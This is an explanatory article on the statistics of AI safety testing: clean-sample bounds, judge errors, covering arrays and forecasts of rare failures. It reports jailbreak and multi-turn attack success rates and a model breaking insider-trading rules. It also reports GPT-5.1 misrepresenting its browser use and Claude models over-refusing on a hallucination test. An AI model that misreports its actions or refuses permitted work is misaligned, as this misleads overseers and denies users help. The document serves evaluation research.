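When Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL's right-turn answers in the rain, the road was clear in every scene and any "no" counted as a failure. They describe the answers as unsafe at least 90% of the time, but in the example they print, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which is overcautious rather than dangerous. LLaVA made a much more worrying mistake when it was shown a barrier and replied that the road was clear.

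The weather figures also show how much a result depends on the prompt distribution. Qwen2-VL answered the right-turn question correctly in 83.2% of clear scenes and 6.0% of rainy ones. Its pass rate would be about 75% if the program generated rain one time in ten, and about 45% if it generated rain half the time.

The privacy test resembles the help desk's problem. Chaudhary and colleagues took ten prompts from the energy company Enron's emails, each asking the model to continue a text with someone's address, and put randomly assembled jailbreak instructions in front of them. For each prompt, a separate verifier bounded the probability of a leak across all the responses the model could give. Averaged over the ten tests, Qwen-3 (4B) kept the address private with probability between 52% and 76%, so it had at least a 24% chance of revealing one. For Llama-3.2 (3B), the interval was 39% to 90%.

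When the researchers instead took one ordinary response to each prompt, the interval for both models was 94% to 99%. The models generated these responses with their default method of choosing tokens, whereas the verifier also counted responses that this method would rarely or never produce. A privacy claim therefore has to specify how the software chooses tokens as part of defining the system.

### Covering combinations of contexts

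A context has many parts that can vary at once. Suppose the help-desk company identifies ten factors, such as the language, the length of the conversation and the type of document retrieved, and allows four settings for each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and running its 500 prompts in all of them would take more than 500 million tests.

A covering array is a much smaller set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. With three factors and two settings each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

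| Test | Language | Conversation | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | new | none |
| 2 | English | long | order record |
| 3 | Portuguese | new | order record |
| 4 | Portuguese | long | none |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of their settings, so every pair appears in at least one test. But no test combines Portuguese, a long conversation and an order record, so an assistant that leaks only when all three coincide would pass every test. A claim that the tests cover every pair of settings is therefore much weaker than a claim that they cover every combination.

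An array for the company's ten factors needs more than 16 tests. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, and each test includes only one of them, so fewer than 16 tests can't cover every pair. With exactly 16, each pair would appear once, so no two tests could have the same settings for more than one factor. For each factor, a test would share its setting with three others, and these groups of three couldn't overlap. Ten factors would therefore require 30 other tests, but there would be only 15.

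In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) constructed an array of 24 tests for twelve factors with four settings each. Deleting two columns leaves an array of 24 tests for ten factors, the smallest known for that case. The minimum for ten such factors is between 17 and 24 tests. According to NIST, the minimum size of a covering array is unknown in most cases.

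Any three factors have 64 combinations of settings, and the array's 24 tests can cover at most 24 of them, so more than 60% of three-way combinations go untested. The tests may also miss a failure that a pair of settings causes only occasionally, since one run may happen to go well. And they can't show the effect of anything the company didn't list as a factor.

Wan and Wang measured how much pairwise coverage misses in real models. They combined five kinds of damage to a photograph with five kinds of damage to the question, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations. They ran all 400 on 1,500 questions with four models to see which failures a smaller set of tests would miss. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that survived all 40 single-damage tests failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of responses to the combinations failed, so an average would have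 hidden how many questions were vulnerable. Rerunning the failures reproduced about 90% of them.

The researchers then treated the kind and strength of damage to the photograph and to the question as four factors and built pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests. These found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, because some failures depend on a particular combination of all four factors, which pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee to test. Also with 25 tests, starting with the strongest damage found 65–68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

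### How much wording and conversation matter

A list with one wording of each request is enough only if other wordings would give the same result. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) checked this for a well-known 2024 prompt in which a model acting as a trader is under pressure to use inside information. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, some similar in length to the original and others much shorter or longer, and ran each one 100 times per model.

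Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt, but in only 1% on shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it in 0% of runs on much shorter versions and about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Testing Llama 3 on only the published prompt, or only on short versions, would have given a misleading picture of how often it breaks the rule.

Henselmans and Libert suspect that the published text entered the models' training data and created a weak spot around itself, though they call the cause an open question. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that wording can matter a great deal. Versions about as long as the original also raised the violation rate, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length. An unpublished scenario of the same length would have been a useful comparison.

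In a five-day project in 2026, trainee researchers reworded prompts that test honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways, from typing errors to changes of tone, and tried them on 14 models. Results varied widely between models and tests. More capable models weren't consistently steadier, and larger changes to a prompt didn't consistently have larger effects. The main exception was that presenting a question as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mostly in weaker models.

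The project mostly failed to identify which rewordings matter, but this doesn't show that wording has no effect. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. The project could also have missed moderate effects, because it used only two or three original prompts per test and four runs of each variation. If the effects are as irregular as they look, testers need to sample many rewordings from the whole family rather than rely on a few known to cause trouble.

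Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests of attacks on 15 commercial models, using about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which attackers adapted to the responses. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, it fell from a relatively high level with single prompts to about 8% in conversations, the lowest of all the models. A model's single-prompt rate therefore isn't even a lower limit on its rate in conversations. Settings also affected the results. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%.

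Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns developers against relying on single-prompt tests. In one example, as Business Standard recounts it, a user seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and reply to whatever the tested model says, then failing the whole conversation if any of the tested model's responses is inappropriate.

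That rule puts a "for all" inside the behaviour test, because every turn has to pass. The claim therefore depends on the length of the conversation. If each turn independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 97% of three-turn conversations pass, but only about 82% of twenty-turn conversations do. Replacing the model that plays the user with a more persistent one also changes the input class.

### Claims that are true but empty

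Suppose the company guarantees that its assistant reveals no private address when a customer uploads a video, but the support page doesn't accept videos. The guarantee is true because it covers no inputs, so there can be no counterexample. The claim that the assistant reveals an address whenever a customer uploads a video is true for the same reason. Logicians call such claims vacuously true.

A claim can also be empty because its condition never occurs. "Whenever the assistant detects an impostor, it passes the conversation to a human" is true of an assistant that never detects anyone. Testers can guard against this by reporting how many of their tests met the condition. Wan and Wang, for example, count a combined failure only if the model answers the undamaged question correctly and copes with each kind of damage separately. By that definition, a model that got every undamaged question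 wrong would have no combined failures. Wan and Wang compared their four models on the 469 of 1,500 questions that all four had answered correctly without damage.

A system can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. The correct answer to the right-turn question in the driving test is always "yes", so a program that prints "yes" regardless of the picture would score 100%. The question about stopping is a better test because the correct answer depends on the scene, so the same program would fail whenever the road was clear.

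The best-known case in AI safety is a system that refuses everything, which would rank first on a test that scores only refusals. Real models can also gain from refusing, to a lesser degree. OpenAI found that Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, which helped them avoid false statements but limited their usefulness. In some conversations, refusing is harmful. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure.

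A safety claim therefore needs a paired claim of usefulness. With *H* for the class of harmful requests and *B* for the class of harmless ones, the pair is:

$$\forall x\in H:\ \Pr[\text{harmful response to }x]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\in B:\ \Pr[\text{unhelpful response to }x]\le\eta$$

The assistant that always apologises meets the first condition even with ε at zero, but fails the second for any η below one. An assistant that does whatever it is told meets the second but fails the first. Anthropic publishes a rate for each condition in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. These are averages over test sets, so they support a weaker claim than the one in the formula.

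The harmless class needs to be defined as carefully as the harmful one. If *B* contained only questions about opening hours, an assistant that refused to discuss any order would satisfy both conditions. *B* should therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a customer asking which email address the company has on file for them.

### Errors in the behaviour test

Testing even a well-defined claim requires a person or an automated judge to recognise failures. According to Business Standard, Anthropic notes that automated judges can overlook harmful information and give higher scores to longer responses and to models from their own developer. They may also pass a harmful response because it includes a warning.

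When failures are rare, even a small error rate in the judge can swamp the result. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The failure rate the judge reports is then, on average:

$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

Suppose one response in a thousand leaks an address, and the judge catches 90% of leaks (*s*) but wrongly flags 2% of clean responses (*f*). The reported rate (*q*) is then about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the true rate (*p*), and about 96% of the flagged responses are clean. If the testers know *s* and *f*, they can recover *p* as (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). But if they measure *f* as 1.9% instead of 2%, their estimate of *p* more than doubles. Having people read the flagged responses removes the false alarms but doesn't find the leaks the judge missed.

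Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify the judge itself in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They fine-tune an existing guard model on labelled pairs of prompts and responses, then bound how often it will misclassify new pairs from the same source. They also use the training examples as evidence for the bound, so they don't have to set aside scarce labelled data for a separate test.

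Ordinarily, performance on training examples is poor evidence, because a model can memorise them. Lamb and colleagues limit this by making the fine-tuned change extremely small. In one configuration of Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, the change takes up 80 bits. It can have at most 2⁸⁰ forms, far too few to memorise arbitrary labels for thousands of examples. With *R̂* for the judge's error rate on *n* training examples and *R* for its true error rate, their bound is equivalent to:

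$$\hat R\log\frac{\hat R}{R}+(1-\hat R)\log\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R}\;\le\;\frac{K+\log\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}$$

The left side is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. *K* is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the change, and β is the chance that the guarantee fails, which Lamb and colleagues set at 5%. If a judge is wrong on 10% of 10,000 training examples and the change is 80 bits, the formula gives an upper limit of about 14% on its true error rate. The change was 576 bits before the researchers made all layers share one scaling number, and at that size the limit is about 21%. Across five guard models and four benchmarks, the size of the change affected the certificates more than the size of the model did.

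The certificate applies only while the source of the responses stays fixed. The company has to compute a new one after any change to the monitored model's weights, the way it chooses tokens, its system prompt or the prompt distribution. Rewriting the help desk's system prompt would void the certificate, as would a new kind of attack that changed the mix of messages. The starting guard model must also be independent of the labelled sample, so the guarantee fails if the guard model's developers had already trained it on those examples. The formula also treats the labels as correct. If the people who labelled the sample missed addresses spelled out in words, a judge that missed them too would still get a good certificate.

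The bound also limits only the average error rate over all responses, which makes it weak when failures are rare. If 2% of the assistant's responses leak an address, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 2% of the time. A certificate limiting its error rate to 5% would be correct, although the judge catches no leaks. To rely on a judge, the company would need separate limits on the share of leaks it misses and the share of clean responses it flags.

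## What testing a sample of prompts can establish

The help-desk company's testers chose their 500 prompts by hand, so nobody can say how the assistant's clean record relates to any wider class of prompts. If they had drawn the 500 at random from a stated prompt distribution, the same record would show with 95% confidence that the assistant would leak an address on fewer than 0.6% of draws from that distribution, including prompts nobody has tested. But this limits only the average leak rate, so the assistant could still leak many addresses over a large number of messages.

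### The bound from a clean sample

Let *p* be the failure rate, averaged over the prompt distribution and over the possible responses to each prompt. If the draws are independent, the probability that *n* responses contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. In a test of that size, an assistant that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of producing no failures, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance. A test with no failures is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

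The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of n prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. Getting the limit below 1% requires 299 prompts with no failures, and getting it below 0.1% requires 2,995.

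The 95% means that if testers repeated the exercise many times with new samples, the limit they calculated would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 0.57% of the time, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

Testers also have to fix the sample size in advance, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for audits of this kind. Suppose a team starts again with 299 new prompts whenever it sees a failure. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it will probably pass within 14 attempts. The same is true if the team tries to repair the assistant before each new attempt but none of the repairs work.

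When a sample contains failures, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Chaudhary and colleagues used for their certificates. With *k* failures in *n* prompts, its 95% limits are the solutions of:

$$\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ failures}\mid p_{\text{low}}]=0.025 \qquad\qquad \Pr[\text{at most } k \text{ failures}\mid p_{\text{high}}]=0.025$$

The lower limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures would be surprisingly high, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would be surprisingly low. For Claude 2, which produced a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts, Kaur gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. If testers need only an upper limit, they can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that limit, which for zero failures gives the formula above. With 520 prompts, one failure instead of none raises this upper limit from 0.57% to 0.91%. A team that wants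 to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 1% needs 473 prompts instead of 299, and must choose that number before testing starts.

### How much a clean benchmark should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't tell a regulator how far a clean result should shift its opinion of a model. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses: that the model fails at some worrying rate *p*, or that it fails at a lower rate *rp*. Kaur sets *r* to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

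$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the initial odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the odds after testing. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. For 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.07 if the higher rate is 1%, but 0.77 if it is 0.1%. A regulator who starts with even odds should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7% if that rate is 1%, but only to 44% if it is 0.1%.

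To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, testers need roughly this many clean prompts:

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

The threshold depends on the costs of error. If the regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as costly as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. Kaur's table of claims gives the number of clean prompts that each claim requires:

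| What a clean result has to do | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put some upper limit on the failure rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time if the model fails at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
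| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that anyone can feasibly test at most 100,000 independent prompts. If so, a clean result can halve the odds that a model fails at the worrying rate only if that rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge can raise a category's worrying rate above this threshold. The threshold applies to fixed sets of prompts, but a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers may provide more evidence in far fewer attempts.

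The figure of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, and some developers can already exceed it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of about 700,000 responses sampled from ChatGPT. With a sample of that size, the boundary would fall to about one in 500,000.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur also compares the weight of a clean result with that of exactly one failure. They are equal when the worrying rate is about:

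$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

For 520 prompts, this crossing point is 0.13%, or one in 750. If the worrying rate is below that, at 0.1% for example, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.2% the clean result is stronger, because it cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.7, while one failure raises them by only 1.2. The crossing point is inversely proportional to the number of prompts in the benchmark.

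Kaur's main example is easy to misread because, at a worrying rate of 1%, both a clean result and a single failure favour the safer hypothesis, though the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. In 520 prompts, testers would expect about five failures from a model that fails 1% of the time and between two and three from one that fails half as often, so a single failure points to the lower rate. With that many prompts, one failure counts against the model only if the worrying rate is below about 0.27%. This reasoning applies only to claims about how often a model fails, since one failure always refutes a claim that it never fails.

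Kaur then applied these calculations to eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass without any failures less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to meet that standard for a 0.1% failure rate. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench and a 73% chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

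Comparing two models takes more data. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. A chance of 80%, the conventional target, would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. At failure rates of 8% and 4%, half the suites are large enough to reach that target.

The audit didn't test any models. It took only the number of items from each suite, and Kaur assumed the failure rates, for which published estimates are scarce. Two of the suites don't measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that check for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the bound for zero failures dates from 1983. The table is the useful part, because a developer can consult it before running a test to see which claims a result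 with no failures would support.

### Why related prompts count for less than their number

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template or by paraphrasing one request. A model tends to pass or fail such prompts together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians who run surveys correct for this with the design effect *D*:

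$$D=1+(m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *n*_eff is the effective sample size. The intra-class correlation ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between families (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). If ρ is 0, related prompts behave as if they were independent. If ρ is 1, every prompt in a family gives the same result, so the family counts as one prompt.

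The correction can be very large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about faults in industrial equipment, includes 5,180 questions built from diagnostic rules, and one rule can produce many questions. All 29 models tested got the same 144 questions wrong, and most of these came from a small set of rules. Suppose the 5,180 questions fell into clusters of 45, with a correlation of 0.90 within clusters. The design effect would be 1 + 44 × 0.90, or about 40, so the questions would provide roughly as much information as 130 independent ones.

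A dataset has no single effective size, because the correlation between its rows depends on what the testers measure. In an experiment from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

The correction is harder to apply to a safety test that finds no failures. Kaur warns against using the design effect here, because it describes the variance of an average and not the probability of seeing no failures, and recommends a beta-binomial model in which each template has its own failure rate. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 within templates. Treating the prompts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, while the beta-binomial model gives about 0.8%. Using the design effect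 of 1.9 would reduce the effective sample size to 274 and raise the limit to 1.1%.

Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because the results don't vary between families. They have to take it from earlier tests or assume a value. A cautious alternative is to count each template once. If the testers drew the 52 templates independently, the upper limit is 5.6%, about ten times the limit for 520 independent prompts.

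### "For each context" and "for every context"

Suppose the help-desk company wants to keep the failure rate below 1% in each of 100 contexts, such as combinations of language and product. It could make either of these claims:

$$\forall c:\ \Pr[p_c\le u_c]\ge 0.95 \qquad\qquad \Pr[\forall c:\ p_c\le u_c]\ge 0.95$$

Here *p_c* is the failure rate in context *c*, *u_c* is the upper limit that the testers calculate for it, and the probability comes from the random choice of test prompts. When "for each context" comes first, each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so the company could expect up to five of its 100 limits to be too low. When "with 95% confidence" comes first, there is at most a 5% chance that at least one of the 100 limits is too low.

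For the weaker claim, 299 prompts without a failure in each context are enough. But suppose the assistant fails on 1% of prompts in each of the 100 contexts, and the company launches it wherever the test finds no failures. On average, about five contexts will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%.

The stronger claim usually relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of each error. The company allows each context a 0.05% chance of error, so that the total for 100 contexts is 5%:

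$$(1-0.01)^n\le\frac{0.05}{100}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge 757$$

That makes 75,700 prompts instead of 29,900. The number per context grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of contexts. Having to test every context increases the total more. For the 1,048,576 combinations of ten factors with four settings each, the company would need 1,678 prompts per combination, or nearly 1.8 billion in total.

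However, 299 prompts per context are enough for the stronger claim too if the company commits in advance to making it only when none of the 100 contexts produces a failure. Any context with a failure rate of 1% or more would then have at least a 95% chance of producing a failure and blocking the claim, whatever the results in the other 99. The company needs the extra prompts if it wants to certify the contexts that pass and leave out the ones that don't.

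Williams and colleagues used a union bound over kinds of failure instead of contexts to test whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had developed any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 responses. A kind with a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten kinds with this rate, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is therefore at most 5%.

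The audit found nothing new, so under these assumptions Williams and colleagues could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind of misbehaviour above that rate. The weakest assumption is that the audit catches everything. The main evidence for it is that the same type of audit would have caught one earlier, fairly common misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

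### Why a sample can't cover every individual prompt

Making the contexts ever smaller eventually leads to a separate guarantee for every prompt. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no method can provide this without assumptions. They study prediction intervals, which are ranges calculated from past data that should contain a new outcome. In their example, a doctor predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure.

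Existing methods can make such ranges correct for 95% of patients on average, whatever the distribution of the data. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman had already proved that no method can guarantee 95% for each individual patient without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average.

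The theorem exempts any individual input with a nonzero probability. This technically covers every prompt in a finite prompt distribution, but the exemption is useful only for prompts common enough to test many times. Suppose two assistants behave identically except on one prompt, which turns up once in a trillion draws and makes one of them leak every time. Almost any sample will give the same results for both, so no calculation based on those results can distinguish them.

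A language model's behaviour can change sharply when a prompt is reworded, as Llama 3's did on shorter versions of the insider-trading prompt. It is therefore risky to get around the problem by assuming that similar prompts get similar responses.

Testing can support a guarantee for every sufficiently large group of prompts. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.01%, then any group that makes up at least 1% of the distribution has a failure rate of at most 1%, because a worse group would push the total above 0.01% by itself. To establish this, the company needs to test 29,956 prompts without a failure, and it doesn't have to name the groups in advance. Covering smaller groups requires more prompts. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do much better than this simple approach if it has to cover every group above a given size.

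### Rare failures over a billion uses

At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, testers need about 3 million independent prompts with no failures. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures over a billion uses is below one, they would need about 3 billion. If they test only 520 prompts and see no failures, the expected number could still be as high as 5.7 million at that confidence level.

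The judge's errors also add up at this scale. If it wrongly flags 2% of clean responses, a sample of 3 million will produce 60,000 false alarms for people to read.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write the next response. The sample was unusually large, at about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

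Testers can do better if they know where failures are likely. Suppose one message in a thousand asks the help desk for an address. If 2,995 prompts drawn from that group produce no leaks, the company can put an upper bound of 0.1% on the group's failure rate. Leaks in response to such requests would then affect at most one message in a million. But other messages may also cause leaks, and bounding those at one in a million would again take about 3 million prompts. For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate to account for this.

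### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Two prompts may both get a refusal when tested, even though one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and they estimate how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set than the one tested.

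The method has three steps. The researchers first measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relationship between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

$$\log \Pr[\text{score}>\psi]\approx a\psi+b$$

Finally, they extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of that distribution's tail is close to linear.

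Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A straight-line forecast multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here one half, for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so it gives 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures, yet the forecast is that someone among 100,000 users will find a prompt that produces the failure one time in ten.

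To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured the probability that each prompt would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the base models behind them produce one specific harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

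The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. For deployments of 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

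The probability of one exact sentence is easy to compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average forecasting error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, though these deployments had at most 10,000 prompts. They also wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs and forecast how likely the worst one was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

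These are forecasts, not bounds. The method has no stated confidence level, and even an unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, whereas a 95% upper limit is too low at most 5% of the time. The line depends on only ten scores, so a different test set can produce a quite different forecast. The experiments also covered deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase.

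*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions that can fail even if test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The first is that the line stays nearly straight far beyond the data, and the second is that the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out worst in deployment. In one of the paper's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Nothing about the ordinary prompts indicated how dangerous the attacks would be.

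They also forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models to make the models' worst failures follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in their two main experiments. They did this only with small models and kinds of prompt that they could include in training.

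## Bounding the risk across all possible responses to a prompt

The help-desk assistant picks its tokens at random, so it can respond to the same request in many ways. As *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out, a refusal shows only that one of those responses was safe. A claim about every prompt must therefore also cover every possible response to each prompt. For short responses, researchers can now check this second part using the model's token probabilities, without waiting for a bad response to occur.

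### Why "never" fails for sampled responses

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) attribute this to training. The training loss is very large when a model gives almost no probability to a token that then appears in the text, so the model learns to give every token at least a little.

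The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a private address takes eight tokens and each has at least a one-in-a-million chance, the assistant produces that address with probability at least 10⁻⁴⁸. Nobody will ever see this happen, but the probability is above zero, so the claim that the assistant never reveals a private address is false. Nearly any string of text has a nonzero probability under any model that samples without restriction, however well its developers trained it. A realistic claim is that the assistant reveals an address with probability at most *t*, where the company chooses *t* based on how harmful the disclosure would be.

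Software can also restrict the sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%. Both give every other token a probability of zero, which makes some responses impossible. A claim that the model never gives a certain kind of response can then be true, but only under that setting, and someone still has to check the responses that remain. Greedy decoding is the most restrictive method because it always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has a single response.

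Many safety tests use greedy decoding because it is easy to repeat, but it can miss many harmful responses that sampling would reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge classified the answers, so these figures may include some false positives.

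*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models trained to forget particular texts. One text was a news story about a Polish bus route whose number changed from 666 to 669. With greedy decoding, three models trained to forget the story didn't give the new number, but each gave it at least once in 64 samples. So did a comparison model retrained without the story, presumably by guessing. A test that required a model never to give the forgotten information would therefore fail even a model that had never learned it.

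### Two assistants with the same average failure rate

Suppose assistant A has a 1% chance of leaking an address on every prompt, while assistant B always leaks one on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. If testers draw prompts at random and take one response to each, they will see about one failure in a hundred from either assistant, so they cannot distinguish the two however many prompts they use. Repeating the prompts that failed does distinguish them, because A will leak again only 1% of the time and B will leak every time.

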